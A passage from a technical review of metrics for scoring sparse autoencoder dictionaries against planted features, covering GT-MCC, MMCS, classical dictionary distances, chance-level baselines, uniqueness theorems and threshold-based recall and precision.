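Feature uniqueness, the share of latents that track distinct features, captures some of what GT-MCC misses. The running example has a uniqueness of 0.5, which helps explain its middling GT-MCC. If each of the four latents instead had cosine 0.65 with its own feature and 0.44 with each of the other three, the GT-MCC would be 0.65, almost the same as before, but the uniqueness would be 1. In that dictionary, each latent has found a different feature but also partly aligns with the others, whereas in the running example several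 latents track the same feature. An experimenter would probably treat the two problems differently.

Uniqueness alone is a weak test because it doesn't measure how close each latent is to its nearest feature. If 4,096 latents pointed in random directions, each would be nearest to a roughly random one of the 16,384 planted features. Together they would match about 3,600 different features, giving a uniqueness of about 0.88. The score also cannot exceed N/M when latents outnumber features. A dictionary with two exact copies of every planted feature scores 0.5, and so does one of the same width with a single copy of each feature and noise in the remaining latents.

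### Older distances between dictionaries

Researchers in neighbouring fields had to compare dictionaries long before SAEs, and they mostly used distances, which are 0 for a perfect match. ICA has the same ambiguities as dictionary learning, because a separation method returns its sources in arbitrary order and at arbitrary strength. The Amari distance, named after Shun-ichi Amari, handles this without any matching. Put the planted directions in the columns of a matrix F and the learned ones in the columns of W, and compute P = W⁻¹F. Each column of P lists how much of every latent it takes to build one planted feature. If recovery is perfect, P has a single non-zero entry in each row and each column. A common form of the distance measures the departure from that pattern:

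(1/2N) [ Σⱼ (Σᵢ |pⱼᵢ| / maxᵢ |pⱼᵢ| − 1) + Σᵢ (Σⱼ |pⱼᵢ| / maxⱼ |pⱼᵢ| − 1) ]

Each bracketed term compares the entries in a row or column with the largest one, so it is 0 when only one entry is non-zero. In the running example, e₂ = 1.67 w₂ − 1.33 w₁, so the column for e₂ contributes 1.33/1.67 = 0.8. The distance over all rows and columns is 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 3 for four features.

GT-MCC uses only the cosines of matched pairs, so a latent whose error lies along one wrong feature counts the same as one whose error is spread over a hundred. The Amari distance also includes the unmatched entries, so it distinguishes the two. But it requires W to be invertible, which means exactly as many latents as dimensions, and superposition rules that out. The table of cosines could replace P, but planted features that overlap would then produce a positive distance even when recovery was perfect.

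Theorists of dictionary learning often use the Frobenius distance, the square root of the sum of squared differences between all the entries of two matrices. Chevallier and colleagues note that it is useless in its plain form, since the learned directions come in a different order. The usual remedy is to take the smallest distance over all signed permutations, meaning all ways of reordering the learned directions and flipping their signs. For directions of length one, the squared distance between a matched pair is 2 − 2|cos|, so at equal width:

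(smallest Frobenius distance)² = 2N (1 − GT-MCC)

The running example has a Frobenius distance of 1.68. The two measures rank dictionaries of the same size identically, but the Frobenius distance penalizes wrong lengths if the experimenter doesn't scale the directions to unit length. It also separates near-perfect scores more clearly. Directions with a cosine of 0.99 are 0.14 apart, about three times the distance of 0.045 at a cosine of 0.999.

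Chevallier and colleagues use the same distance between individual directions, d = √(2 − 2|cos|), to build scores for whole sets. One is the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from any planted feature to its closest latent or from any latent to its closest planted feature. In the running example it is 0.894, the distance from e₂ to w₂, and improving any other latent would not change it.

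The Hausdorff distance penalizes one missed feature or stray latent as heavily as a thousand. GT-MCC, by contrast, averages over features, so one missed feature has little effect, and it leaves out stray latents when the dictionary is wide. But the Hausdorff distance is too severe for most SAE experiments, because one dead latent left in a random direction would determine the result. *Multiple Instance Learning with the Optimal Sub-Pattern Assignment Metric* (2017), which compares sets of data points, also criticizes the Hausdorff distance for its sensitivity to outliers and adds that it ignores the number of elements in each set. For dictionaries, this means that ten copies of a latent give the same distance as one.

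A measure by Skretting and Engan, which Chevallier and colleagues review, uses a mean instead of the Hausdorff distance's maximum. It converts the best cosine for each planted feature and each latent to an angle, then averages all the angles together, so it combines the two versions of MMCS from the previous section. The average angle in the running example is 30 degrees. Missed features and stray latents both raise the average, but one latent can still be the best match for several features.

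The Wasserstein distance, which Chevallier and colleagues favour, is the closest to GT-MCC. Each planted feature starts with a weight of 1/N, and each latent has room for a weight of 1/M. All the weight must be moved from the features to the latents, and each move adds an amount that depends on the weight moved and on how far apart the two directions are. The Wasserstein distance is based on the smallest possible total. In one common version, each move adds the weight times the squared distance between the directions, and the score is the square root of the smallest total.

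With equal numbers of features and latents, the optimal transport plan pairs them one-to-one, and the squared Wasserstein distance equals 2(1 − GT-MCC). With unequal numbers this equality no longer holds, because all of the features' mass has to move and every latent has to receive its share. The counterpart of GT-MCC is then the plan's average cosine, weighted by the mass moved between each feature and latent. In the running example, it falls from 0.647 to 0.636 when w₄ is deleted, to 0.604 when w₂ is also deleted, and to 0.25 when only w₁ remains, whereas GT-MCC rises to 1 over the same deletions. Spare latents also affect the distance, since mass has to travel to each of them. Mass sent to a near-copy of a planted feature adds little to the distance, while mass sent to a latent in a meaningless direction adds a lot.

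Chevallier and colleagues tested their distance on 50 planted directions in 20 dimensions, with three active in each signal. They report that it varied less between runs than Skretting and Engan's measure and that noise in the data did not affect it. However, at one point they describe a transport plan whose entries are all equal, which would match every direction in one dictionary equally with every direction in the other and leave nothing to minimise. If they computed the distance that way, it would be an average over all pairs of directions, good matches and bad, and that alone would make it barely respond to noise.

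All of these distances treat w and −w as the same direction, so two different dictionaries can be at distance zero, which makes the distances pseudo-metrics. The same three researchers discuss this in *Metrics for Multivariate Dictionaries* (2013), where they define Hausdorff and Wasserstein distances for dictionaries whose elements are matrices, such as patterns across several EEG channels. They consider ignoring sign desirable for their data, but it is a defect for a ReLU SAE trained on positive strengths. The experimenter can remove the defect by using the signed cosine in d.

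### A test at matched width

Song and colleagues used GT-MCC to compare two SAE designs on a very small problem. They drew 16 random directions in 8 dimensions as the planted features and built 50,000 inputs, each from three randomly chosen features with strengths from a normal distribution. One design was a TopK SAE that kept three latents per input, the true number of features. The other, which they call the standard SAE, had ReLU latents and an L1 penalty. Both had 16 latents, one per planted feature, and they trained each design from five random starts.

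The TopK SAE reached a GT-MCC of 0.97. The standard SAE peaked at 0.72 during training and then declined to 0.63. In eight dimensions, random directions would account for a good part of that score, so the standard SAE recovered the planted features poorly.

Song and colleagues attribute the gap to TopK's fixed sparsity, but the signs of the feature strengths may also have contributed. With normally distributed strengths, a ReLU SAE needs two latents per feature, one for each sign, so the standard SAE would have needed 32 latents instead of 16. In their mathematical argument, they use a TopK encoder that picks the largest values by magnitude and keeps their signs. If the trained TopK SAE worked that way too, 16 latents were enough for it but too few for the standard SAE.

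The result also depends on the setting. Choi and colleagues found that TopK did much worse than a ReLU SAE when there were eight or more features per dimension; there are two here. Song and colleagues report that setting TopK's k too high or too low reduces its GT-MCC, and nobody knows the right k for a real language model.

### Why one answer is right

Scoring an SAE against planted features is fair only if no quite different dictionary explains the data equally well, because an SAE that learned such a dictionary would not deserve a penalty. Song and colleagues use a theorem from Hillar and Sommer (2011), *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, to show that no such dictionary exists under certain conditions.

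The main condition is the spark condition on the dictionary. If at most k features fire on any input, the dictionary meets this condition when no two different sets of strengths, each with at most k non-zero entries, produce the same activation vector. For example, suppose the planted features include e₁, e₂ and (e₁ + e₂)/√2, and up to two can fire at once. The input (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0) could then come from the third feature alone at strength 1, or from e₁ and e₂ together at strength 0.71. The spark condition fails, and no SAE could distinguish the two cases.

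The spark condition is named after the spark of a dictionary, which is the size of the smallest group of its directions that are linearly dependent, meaning that some weighted sum of them, with weights that are not all zero, equals zero. The condition holds exactly when the spark is greater than 2k. Random directions in D dimensions almost surely have a spark of D + 1, the largest possible when there are more directions than dimensions. In the test by Song and colleagues, D = 8 and k = 3, so the spark is 9, which is greater than 2k = 6.

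The theorem compares two dictionaries of the same width that both meet the condition. If both reconstruct the same data exactly, with at most k active directions per input, and the data include a sufficiently rich collection of inputs, the dictionaries are identical except for the order, length and sign of their directions. GT-MCC is unaffected by these three differences, so if one dictionary is the planted one, the other must have a GT-MCC of 1.

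To apply this to a trained SAE, Song and colleagues require three conditions. The SAE must have fixed sparsity, which TopK guarantees by construction. Its reconstruction error must be close to zero on the rich collection of inputs. Finally, decoding any set of k strengths and encoding the result must return the same strengths, a condition they call the round trip.

If the round trip always succeeds, the spark condition must hold. If the condition failed, two different sets of strengths would decode to the same activation vector. The encoder always gives the same output for the same input, so it would return a single set of strengths for both, and the round trip would fail for at least one of them.

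An ordinary encoder cannot pass the round trip exactly. To return every strength correctly when any two latents fire together, each latent's encoder vector would have to be perpendicular to the decoder directions of all the others. This is possible for at most D latents in D dimensions, and an SAE usually has more. The proof still holds if the encoder's error stays below about 70 per cent of the length of the vector of strengths it should return, because two clashing sets of strengths can always be chosen with no latent in common, which puts them far apart. But the encoder must stay within this limit for every possible combination of k latents, including combinations that never occur in the data.

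The theorem's condition that the data be rich is harder to meet. Its collection of inputs has k × C(M, k)² members, where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k latents from M. For 16 latents and k = 3, that is 3 × 560² = 940,800, about 19 times the number of inputs in the test. The TopK SAE still recovered the features, which is consistent with the theorem because that amount of data is sufficient but not necessary. Song and colleagues trained an SAE of width 16,384 on a language model with 500 million inputs, whereas the theorem's collection for that width would have about 36 quadrillion even at k = 2.

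In *Position*, an earlier version of the paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) made the bolder claim that TopK's training objective directly optimises for the theorem's prerequisites. The 2026 version concedes that nobody can check the assumption about rich data from a finite sample, and treats agreement between SAEs on real activations as evidence of consistency, not a formal guarantee.

Later work relaxes some of the conditions. In *On the Uniqueness and Stability of Dictionaries for Sparse Representation*, Garfinkle and Hillar (2019) prove that some or all of the original directions can be recovered from noisy data even when the dictionary fails the spark condition or the experimenter overestimates its size. They also show that far fewer combinations of active features can be enough. An SAE much narrower than the planted set remains a difficult case, because these arguments assume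 exact or nearly exact reconstruction, and such an SAE generally can't reconstruct the data exactly with k latents.

An SAE can miss the planted features even when they are the unique solution. The data of Korznikov and colleagues have 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, so their spark is 101, and the spark condition holds for up to 50 active features. Only about 20 fire on a typical input. The planted features are therefore the right target by this standard, but the BatchTopK SAE missed nearly all of them. The theorem covers dictionaries that already fit the data exactly, but it does not guarantee that training by gradient descent will find one.

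## What random directions score

A dictionary of random directions gets a positive MMCS and GT-MCC because both metrics score each planted feature by its best match among many latents, and the highest of many random cosines is well above zero. Random directions get an MMCS of about 0.68 with 16 latents in 8 dimensions, and about 0.14 with 4,096 latents in 768 dimensions. An MMCS of 0.5 would therefore be below the random score in the first case and far above it in the second.

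### One random direction

To calculate the chance level, start with one planted feature and one random latent. A simple way to draw a random direction in D dimensions is to draw D independent numbers g₁, g₂, …, from a normal distribution and scale the resulting vector to length one. No direction is special, so the planted feature can lie along the first axis. The squared cosine between the two is then:

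cos² = g₁² / (g₁² + g₂² + … + g_D²)

The squared cosine between a uniformly random direction and a fixed feature in D dimensions follows a Beta distribution with parameters 1/2 and (D − 1)/2. Its mean is 1/D, because the random direction's squared cosines with D perpendicular axes are equal on average and add up to 1. The typical size of the cosine is therefore about 1/√D, which is 0.35 in 8 dimensions, 0.1 in 100 and 0.04 in 768.

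The Beta distribution also gives the probability that a random latent comes close to the feature. In 8 dimensions, their absolute cosine similarity exceeds 0.5 about 17 per cent of the time, 0.68 about 4.4 per cent of the time, and 0.8 about 1 per cent of the time.

### The best of many

MMCS takes the best of M latents. If one random latent beats a cosine t with probability p, all M latents fall short of t with probability (1 − p)ᴹ. The median of the best cosine is the t at which this equals one half, and for small p that happens when:

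M × p ≈ ln 2 ≈ 0.69

With 16 latents, p has to be about 0.043, and a cosine of 0.68 has almost exactly that probability in 8 dimensions. The chance level is therefore about 0.68.

A shortcut avoids the Beta distribution. In many dimensions, the probability of beating t shrinks roughly like exp(−Dt²/2). Setting M × exp(−Dt²/2) to 1 and solving for t gives:

chance ≈ √(2 ln M / D)

The chance level depends strongly on the dimension but only weakly on the width, which enters through its logarithm. In 768 dimensions, quadrupling the width from 4,096 to 16,384 latents raises the chance level from 0.135 to 0.147.

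The chance levels below are calculated from these formulas, not taken from the papers. Each is the median of the highest cosine similarity between one planted feature and any of M random latents.

| Experiment | Latents (M) | Dimensions (D) | Chance, absolute cosine | Chance, signed cosine | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 16 | 8 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Plascencia | 256 | 64 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.42 |
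| Korznikov and colleagues | 3,200 | 100 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.40 |
| Conjecture | 512 | 256 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Chanin and Garriga-Alonso | 4,096 | 768 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.15 |

The shortcut always gives too high a value, by about a tenth in most of these settings and by much more in 8 dimensions. MMCS is a mean, not a median, but the two differ by less than 0.01 in all five settings.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso drew 16,384 planted features at random and measured an average absolute cosine of about 0.15 between each feature and its nearest neighbour. This is close to the 0.147 that the formula predicts for the best of 16,383 random directions.

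In the experiments of Choi and colleagues, the TopK SAE scored 0.18 with 12,288 planted features in 768 dimensions. The best of 12,288 random latents would have a cosine of about 0.14, so the SAE did barely better than an untrained one. The ReLU SAE's 0.37 was also low, but clearly above chance. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four SAE designs on the public benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, where the lowest MMCS was 0.31, more than twice the chance level. A given random direction in 768 dimensions has less than a 1 in 10¹⁷ chance of reaching 0.31, whereas one in 8 dimensions has about a 1 in 14 chance of reaching 0.63.

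### Competition and choice

GT-MCC has a lower chance level than MMCS when the two sets are the same size, because each random latent can be matched to only one feature. Suppose we match 16 planted features in 8 dimensions to 16 random latents one at a time, giving each feature the best latent left. The first feature gets the best of all 16 latents and scores about 0.68 on average, while the last gets the one remaining latent and scores about 0.29. The average over all 16 features is about 0.57. The Hungarian algorithm finds a better matching, but its score can't exceed the MMCS of 0.68. A rough calculation that treats the 256 cosines as independent puts the chance GT-MCC a little above 0.6.

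One-to-one matching lowers the chance level much less in larger experiments. With 3,200 random latents in 100 dimensions, the drop is only about 0.01, because a feature's second- or third-closest latent is nearly as close as its closest.

When there are far fewer latents than planted features, latents rarely compete for the same feature, and having many features to match raises the chance level. A random latent matched to the closest of 800 planted features scores about 0.90 in 8 dimensions, 0.33 in 100 and 0.12 in 768. Song and colleagues measured a GT-MCC of 0.75 with 80 latents and 800 features. That score would be below chance in 8 dimensions and well above it in 100, so a GT-MCC is nearly impossible to interpret without the dimension.

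### The eight-dimensional test again

The chance level matters most for the test in which a TopK SAE reached a GT-MCC of 0.97 and a standard SAE ended at 0.63. In that test, 16 random directions would score a little above 0.6, so the standard SAE ended at about chance level, and its peak of 0.72 was only modestly better. Chance cannot plausibly explain the TopK SAE's 0.97.

An SAE's score before training would directly measure chance, since its decoder usually starts out random. Song and colleagues plot GT-MCC and PW-MCC over training, on axes whose lowest labels are 0.45 for the standard SAE and 0.4 for the TopK SAE. This suggests that at least one of the two scores was that low at some point, probably early on. If GT-MCC began there, the initial directions scored lower than independent random ones should, perhaps because they were bunched together. The standard SAE would then have improved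 during training, but only to the level that evenly spread random directions reach.

A test this small is also noisy. The MMCS of 16 random latents varies by about 0.03 from one draw to the next, so differences of a few hundredths could easily be due to chance. With thousands of planted features, the chance level barely varies.

### Correcting for chance

A simple correction rescales the score so that chance becomes 0 and perfect recovery stays at 1:

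corrected score = (score − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score has the same form as Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement between two raters. If an SAE has exact copies of a share q of the planted features, and its best cosines with the others are at chance, its MMCS is q + (1 − q) × chance and its corrected score is q.

For the eight-dimensional test, a chance level of 0.60 gives corrected scores of 0.93 for the TopK SAE and 0.08 for the standard SAE. A chance level of 0.65 gives 0.91 and −0.06. Uncertainty about the chance level therefore hardly affects the TopK SAE's score, but it determines whether the standard SAE's score is above chance.

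The chance level has to follow the same rule as the score. A signed MMCS needs a signed chance level, and GT-MCC needs one that accounts for one-to-one matching. The safest method is to draw a few hundred random dictionaries of the right size and score them with the same code. This also works when the planted features are unevenly spread and the Beta formula is not exact.

A larger problem is that the latents of a failed SAE aren't random directions. Training pulls latents towards the data, which is made of planted features. A latent that blends ten perpendicular features in equal parts has a cosine of 0.32 with each, more than twice the chance level in 768 dimensions, although it has recovered none of them. An SAE full of such latents would have a corrected score of about 0.2, the same as one that found a fifth of the features exactly and missed the others. A dictionary with many near-copies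 of a few directions can instead score below chance, because each feature has fewer distinct latents to match.

A random baseline's score also depends on the distribution its directions are drawn from. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on a real language model with two kinds of random decoder, whose directions stayed fixed during training. In one setting, directions drawn uniformly from the sphere gave an explained variance of 0.43. Directions drawn to match the covariance of the model's activations, and so more likely to point where the activations vary most, gave 0.57. Neither decoder had learned any individual feature, so comparing a trained SAE with the weaker baseline makes it look better than it should.

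### Control dictionaries

Formulas can predict the cosine scores, but not how an untrained SAE would do on a score that depends on its encoder. For such scores, an experimenter can build SAEs of known quality and score them the same way as trained ones. Chanin does this in the 2026 audit of SAE benchmarks, starting from a JumpReLU SAE with 4,096 latents and an L0 of about 25. In a JumpReLU SAE, each latent fires only above a learned threshold.

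The first control replaces the SAE's weights with random ones, so its latents may fire far too often or too rarely. Without a threshold or an offset, for example, a random encoder direction fires on about half of all inputs, which would make thousands of latents active at once. The second control also has random weights, but Chanin tunes its threshold until about 25 latents fire on each input, so sparsity can't explain a difference between this control and the trained SAE. The tuning doesn't affect MMCS or GT-MCC, because a threshold doesn't change the decoder directions. By the formula, both random controls should have a GT-MCC of about 0.15, whereas the trained SAEs in the audit scored between 0.56 and 0.79. Corrected for the random baseline, the trained SAEs' range is roughly 0.48 to 0.75.

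Chanin also built a control with matched L0 for a public SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google language model. That SAE has 16,384 latents, of which about 125 fire on each input. Gemma-2-2B has no planted features to compare with, so Chanin reports six benchmark scores in the appendix instead.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Trained SAE | Random SAE, same L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing | A classifier can read a concept from five latents | 0.858 | 0.744 |
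| sae-probes | The same, on many more datasets | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Autointerp | A written description predicts when a latent fires | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | Editing latents changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.697 | 0.291 |
| SCR | Removing a few latents removes a classifier's bias | 0.208 | −0.002 |
| TPP | Removing a few latents harms one classifier and spares the rest | 0.046 | 0.002 |

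The trained SAE has the best score on every row, but its margins on the first three are smaller than they look. In sparse probing, random guessing would score about 0.5, while the random SAE scores 0.744. Random projections of an activation vector preserve much of its information, and the classifier can use the five most informative of 16,384 latents, so selecting the best of many raises the score, as it does in MMCS. The trained SAE covers 72 per cent of the distance from guessing to a perfect score, and only 45 per cent of the distance from the random SAE's score.

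The control differs from the trained SAE in its thresholds. Chanin gives all the random latents the same threshold, while the trained SAE has a separate one for each latent, ranging from 2.6 to 16.8. The argument for a single threshold is that a random encoder has no learned structure that separate thresholds could help capture.

Korznikov and colleagues use a less extreme control, in which training can move each decoder direction but must keep its cosine with its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. They calculate that, with 73,728 latents in 2,304 dimensions, the probability that any latent could reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. A latent can still move part of the way toward it. The closest random start typically has a cosine of about 0.09 with the feature, an angle of 85 degrees. The constraint lets it turn by up to 37 degrees, which could bring it within 48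 degrees of the feature, a cosine of 0.67. Because this control can learn partial matches, a good score from it is weaker evidence that a benchmark rewards randomness than the same score from a fully frozen decoder.

At the other end of the scale is Chanin's oracle, whose latents copy the 4,096 planted features that fire most often. It gets a GT-MCC of 1, but its MMCS over all the planted features would be only about 0.35. An experimenter who wants to know how well a narrow SAE did for its size can put the oracle's score in place of the 1 in the correction:

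(score − chance) / (oracle − chance)

Comparing trained SAEs with an oracle can also expose a faulty benchmark. No trained SAE should beat the oracle by much on a score that measures recovery, but 11 of the 35 trained SAEs beat it on SCR.

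## Cosine thresholds, precision and recall

A mean cosine does not measure how many planted features the SAE found. To count them, the experimenter chooses a minimum cosine, called the recovery threshold, and treats a planted feature as found if its cosine with at least one latent reaches that threshold. A result such as "the SAE found 43 per cent of the features" is easier to grasp than a mean cosine of 0.65, but it depends heavily on the threshold, and researchers have used values from 0.8 to 0.99.

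### The K-SVD test

The practice is older than SAEs. K-SVD is a dictionary-learning algorithm from 2006, and its inventors tested it on artificial data much like that used in later SAE experiments. They planted 50 random directions in 20 dimensions and made 1,500 signals, each combining three of the directions with random strengths, so each direction appeared in about 90 signals. They ran the test without noise and with three levels of noise.

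K-SVD alternates between two steps. It holds its directions fixed and searches for a good combination of three for each signal, then updates the directions one at a time. After 80 rounds, the inventors took each planted direction d, found the closest learned direction d̃, and computed:

1 − |d · d̃|

In the K-SVD recovery test, a planted direction counted as found if its absolute cosine with a learned direction was above 0.99. The test was repeated 50 times at each noise level, and each run was scored by how many of the 50 planted directions K-SVD found. Using the absolute value is reasonable because K-SVD can give a direction a negative strength, so a flipped copy works as well as the original.

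This rule allows one learned direction to count for two planted ones, but at a threshold of 0.99 that can happen only if the two planted directions are within about 16 degrees of each other. The inventors separately recommended checking during training for pairs of learned directions that had come too close together, and replacing one of each pair with a poorly represented signal.

*Dictionary learning* (2018) reports that algorithms of this kind usually recover 90 to 100 per cent of the planted directions on synthetic data. However, they must be given the number of directions and the number active in each signal, and nobody knows either number for a language model.

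SAE researchers kept the threshold but lowered it. Plascencia requires a cosine of 0.95 and also counts how many features reach 0.90. *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers* uses 0.9 to compare two SAEs. Korznikov and colleagues count cosines above 0.8, and report that a BatchTopK SAE found only 3 of 3,200 features by that measure.

### How much error each threshold allows

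A latent of length one that has cosine c with a planted feature f can be split into two perpendicular parts:

w = c f + √(1 − c²) g

Here g is a direction perpendicular to f. The part along f has squared length c², and the part along g has squared length 1 − c². In the running example, w₂ = 0.8 e₁ + 0.6 e₂, so 36 per cent of its squared length lies along e₂.

| Threshold | Largest angle | Squared length off the true direction | Cosine two planted features need for one latent to match both |
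|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% | 0.96 |
| 0.95 | 18° | 10% | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 37° | 36% | 0.28 |

A cosine threshold of 0.8 is much looser than one of 0.99. A latent that just passes at 0.99 has about one unit of error orthogonal to the feature for every seven units of the feature itself, while one that just passes at 0.8 has three units of error for every four. The threshold limits only the relative size of the error, so a latent that mixes in a single wrong feature passes as easily as one whose error is spread thinly over hundreds.

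The last column comes from the angles. If a latent lies within an angle θ of two planted features, those features are at most 2θ apart, so their cosine is at least cos 2θ = 2τ² − 1, where τ = cos θ is the threshold. Random planted features almost never have a cosine of 0.8 with each other, and seldom 0.62, but they can easily reach 0.28. By the formula for chance levels, a typical feature in the data of Korznikov and colleagues has a cosine of about 0.34 with its nearest neighbour. A latent halfway between the two would have a cosine of 0.82 with each, so a threshold of 0.8 would count both as found. This double counting can't have inflated the BatchTopK result much, since only three features passed.

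### Precision and recall

Counting the planted features that have a match gives recall. Counting the latents that have a match gives precision:

recall(τ) = (number of planted features whose best cosine is at least τ) / N

precision(τ) = (number of latents whose best cosine is at least τ) / M

Both concern directions only. Researchers also use the words for how well a latent's firing predicts a feature's firing, where they count inputs instead.

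These definitions let one latent match several features and several latents match one feature. The stricter version allows each feature and each latent to appear in at most one pair. Let K be the largest number of pairs that can be formed under this rule with every cosine at least τ. One-to-one recall is then K/N, and one-to-one precision is K/M. Plascencia finds K by exact maximum matching, which maximizes the number of pairs that meet the threshold, whereas the Hungarian algorithm maximizes the total cosine.

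The four-feature example has equal numbers of features and latents, so its one-to-one precision and recall are always the same.

| Threshold | Recall | Precision | One-to-one precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.95 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.9 | 1/4 | 2/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.8 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 0.7 | 3/4 | 4/4 | 2/4 |
| 0.6 | 4/4 | 4/4 | 3/4 |

At 0.9, the SAE has found only e₁, but both w₁ and its near-duplicate w₄ match it, so precision is 2/4. At 0.8, w₂ also matches e₁, and precision rises to 3/4 although recall has not moved. (The cosine of w₂ is exactly 0.8, so a rule that required more than 0.8 would leave it out. Exact ties like this hardly ever happen with trained SAEs.)

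Recall jumps most between thresholds of 0.8 and 0.7. The merged latent w₃ has a cosine of 0.707 with both e₃ and e₄, so lowering the threshold from 0.71 to 0.70 raises recall from 1/4 to 3/4. At any threshold below 0.707, a latent that blends two perpendicular features equally counts as finding both. One-to-one matching pairs w₃ with only one of e₃ and e₄, which cuts recall to 2/4. At 0.6, e₂ also counts as found, although the latent that matches it points mostly along e₁.

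One-to-one precision also falls when an SAE has duplicate latents, which neither MMCS nor GT-MCC penalizes. An SAE whose four latents are all copies of e₁ has a one-to-one precision of 1/4, but a precision of 1 under the looser rule. However, an SAE with many more latents than planted features also has low one-to-one precision, even if its directions are good. A dictionary eight times as wide as the planted set, like Conjecture's largest, has a one-to-one precision of at most 1/8. The benchmark of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso instead has four planted features for every latent, which limits one-to-one recall to 1/4.

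Plascencia applies a second cut-off to the SAE as a whole, which counts as recovering the dictionary only if each of the 256 planted features has its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95. An SAE that found 255 features would fail, as would any SAE with fewer than 256 latents. The paper therefore also reports the fraction of features matched, which is the one-to-one recall.

### A threshold set by the planted features

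Chen and colleagues do not choose a round number. Their Feature Recovery Rate (FRR) is recall without one-to-one matching, using absolute cosines, and they derive the threshold from the planted directions:

τ = cos(θ/3), where θ is the smallest angle between any two planted features

In one experiment, with 256 features in 48 dimensions, this gives a threshold of 0.946. That implies that the closest two features were about 57 degrees apart and that a latent had to come within 19 degrees of a feature to count.

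The reason for dividing by three is that each planted feature gets a cone of directions around it, and the cones cannot overlap. A latent inside one cone is at least 2θ/3 from every other feature, or twice as far as it can be from its own. No latent can then count for two features, so recall is the same with or without one-to-one matching. (The guarantee is slightly looser for absolute cosines, because two planted features can point in nearly opposite directions, but randomly drawn features are unlikely to be close enough to opposite for this to matter.)

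This threshold has a clear geometric meaning, but its strictness varies between datasets. If all the planted features are perpendicular, as in the running example, θ is 90 degrees and the threshold is only 0.866. For random directions, the threshold would be roughly 0.94 with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and 0.90 with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. A single close pair also sets the threshold for every feature. Adding one feature at 30 degrees from an existing one would raise the threshold to 0.985, even for features far from both.

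FRR also does not measure what the remaining latents have learned. The SAE in the 256-feature experiment had 2,048 latents, so an FRR of 1 would leave 1,792 of them unaccounted for.

Chen and colleagues used FRR to test how much planted features can fire together before an SAE confuses them. They measured this overlap as the largest share, across all pairs in the dataset, of one feature's inputs on which the other also fires. Their theory requires this share to stay well below 1/√N, which is 1/16 for 256 features. In their experiments, FRR declined sharply as the share approached that value.

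They also plotted histograms of the best cosines with the share below the limit and exactly at the limit. Only the first histogram had a clear peak, which they interpret as successful learning. Such histograms show whether the choice of threshold matters. If the best cosines form one group near 1 and another near chance, every threshold in the gap between them gives the same count. If they are spread out between 0.5 and 0.95, the count depends almost entirely on the threshold the experimenter chooses.

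### Why recovery percentages are not comparable

The tests described so far differ in nearly every choice that affects the count.

| Test | Threshold | Cosine | Can one latent count for two features? | Planted features | Active per input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-SVD | above 0.99 | absolute | yes, but only if they nearly coincide | 50 in 20 dimensions | 3 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.946 | absolute | no, because of how they set the threshold | 256 in 48 dimensions | 3 |
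| Plascencia | 0.95 | signed | no | 256 in 64 dimensions | up to about 8 |
| Korznikov and colleagues | above 0.8 | signed | yes | 3,200 in 100 dimensions | about 20 |

The threshold alone can change a result by more than a factor of ten. The table below shows Plascencia's two counts for the same SAEs, at three L1 penalties and two widths. In all four settings, half of the candidate parent-child pairs were nested, and each figure is the mean of 20 training runs.

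| Latents | L1 penalty | Median best cosine | Features at 0.90 or above | Features matched at 0.95 or above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.001 | 0.572 | 6.0% | 0.1% |
| 256 | 0.003 | 0.727 | 9.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 0.01 | 0.584 | 0% | 0% |
| 512 | 0.001 | 0.712 | 13.4% | 3.6% |

With 256 latents and a penalty of 0.003, the SAEs found 9 per cent of the features at a cosine threshold of 0.90 and 0.5 per cent at 0.95. One-to-one matching, used only for the second count, can't explain the drop. A latent could match two features at 0.90 only if the cosine between those features were at least 0.62, and the closest pair among 256 random directions in 64 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.5.

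Raising the cosine threshold from 0.90 to 0.95 divided the count by about 18 for the SAEs with 256 latents and a penalty of 0.003, but by less than 4 for those with 512 latents. Converting a published percentage from one threshold to another therefore requires the underlying cosines.

The data affects recovery scores as much as the threshold does. K-SVD's inventors noted that a rival algorithm came closer to K-SVD's detection rate when they changed the dictionary size, for example to 30 directions in 20 dimensions, and ran the algorithms for longer. The gap between two algorithms therefore depends partly on the test. Korznikov and colleagues' data has 32 planted features per dimension, compared with 2.5 in the K-SVD data, and several times as many active features per input, so comparing the two tests does not show how much of the difference in recovery is due to the learning method.

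Shi and colleagues describe a similar problem in the theory of superposition, which asks how many dimensions a layer needs for its features to be readable. Two bounds can appear to conflict because they assume different decoders, distributions of feature strengths, or permitted errors. A recovery percentage likewise needs to be reported with at least the threshold, the sign convention, the matching rule, both set sizes and the generator.

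### Reporting the whole curve

An experimenter who has computed the best cosines can report recall at every threshold instead of one. *Sparse representation of signals with the K-SVD algorithm*, a blog post about reimplementing K-SVD, does this by replacing the fixed tolerance of 0.01 with a variable ε and counting the successes for each value:

P(ε) = number of planted directions with 1 − |d · d̃| < ε

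A recovery curve plots recall against the threshold. Recall starts at 1 when the threshold is very low and falls as the threshold rises. For random latents, nearly all of the fall happens around the chance level, so the part of a trained SAE's curve to the left of that level contains almost no information.

The curve includes the other summaries. The median best cosine is the threshold at which the curve crosses one half. If no best cosine is negative, the area under the curve equals the MMCS, because a feature whose best cosine is c counts as found for exactly the thresholds from 0 to c. In the running example, recall is 1 up to a threshold of 0.6, 3/4 from there to 0.707, and 1/4 from there to 1:

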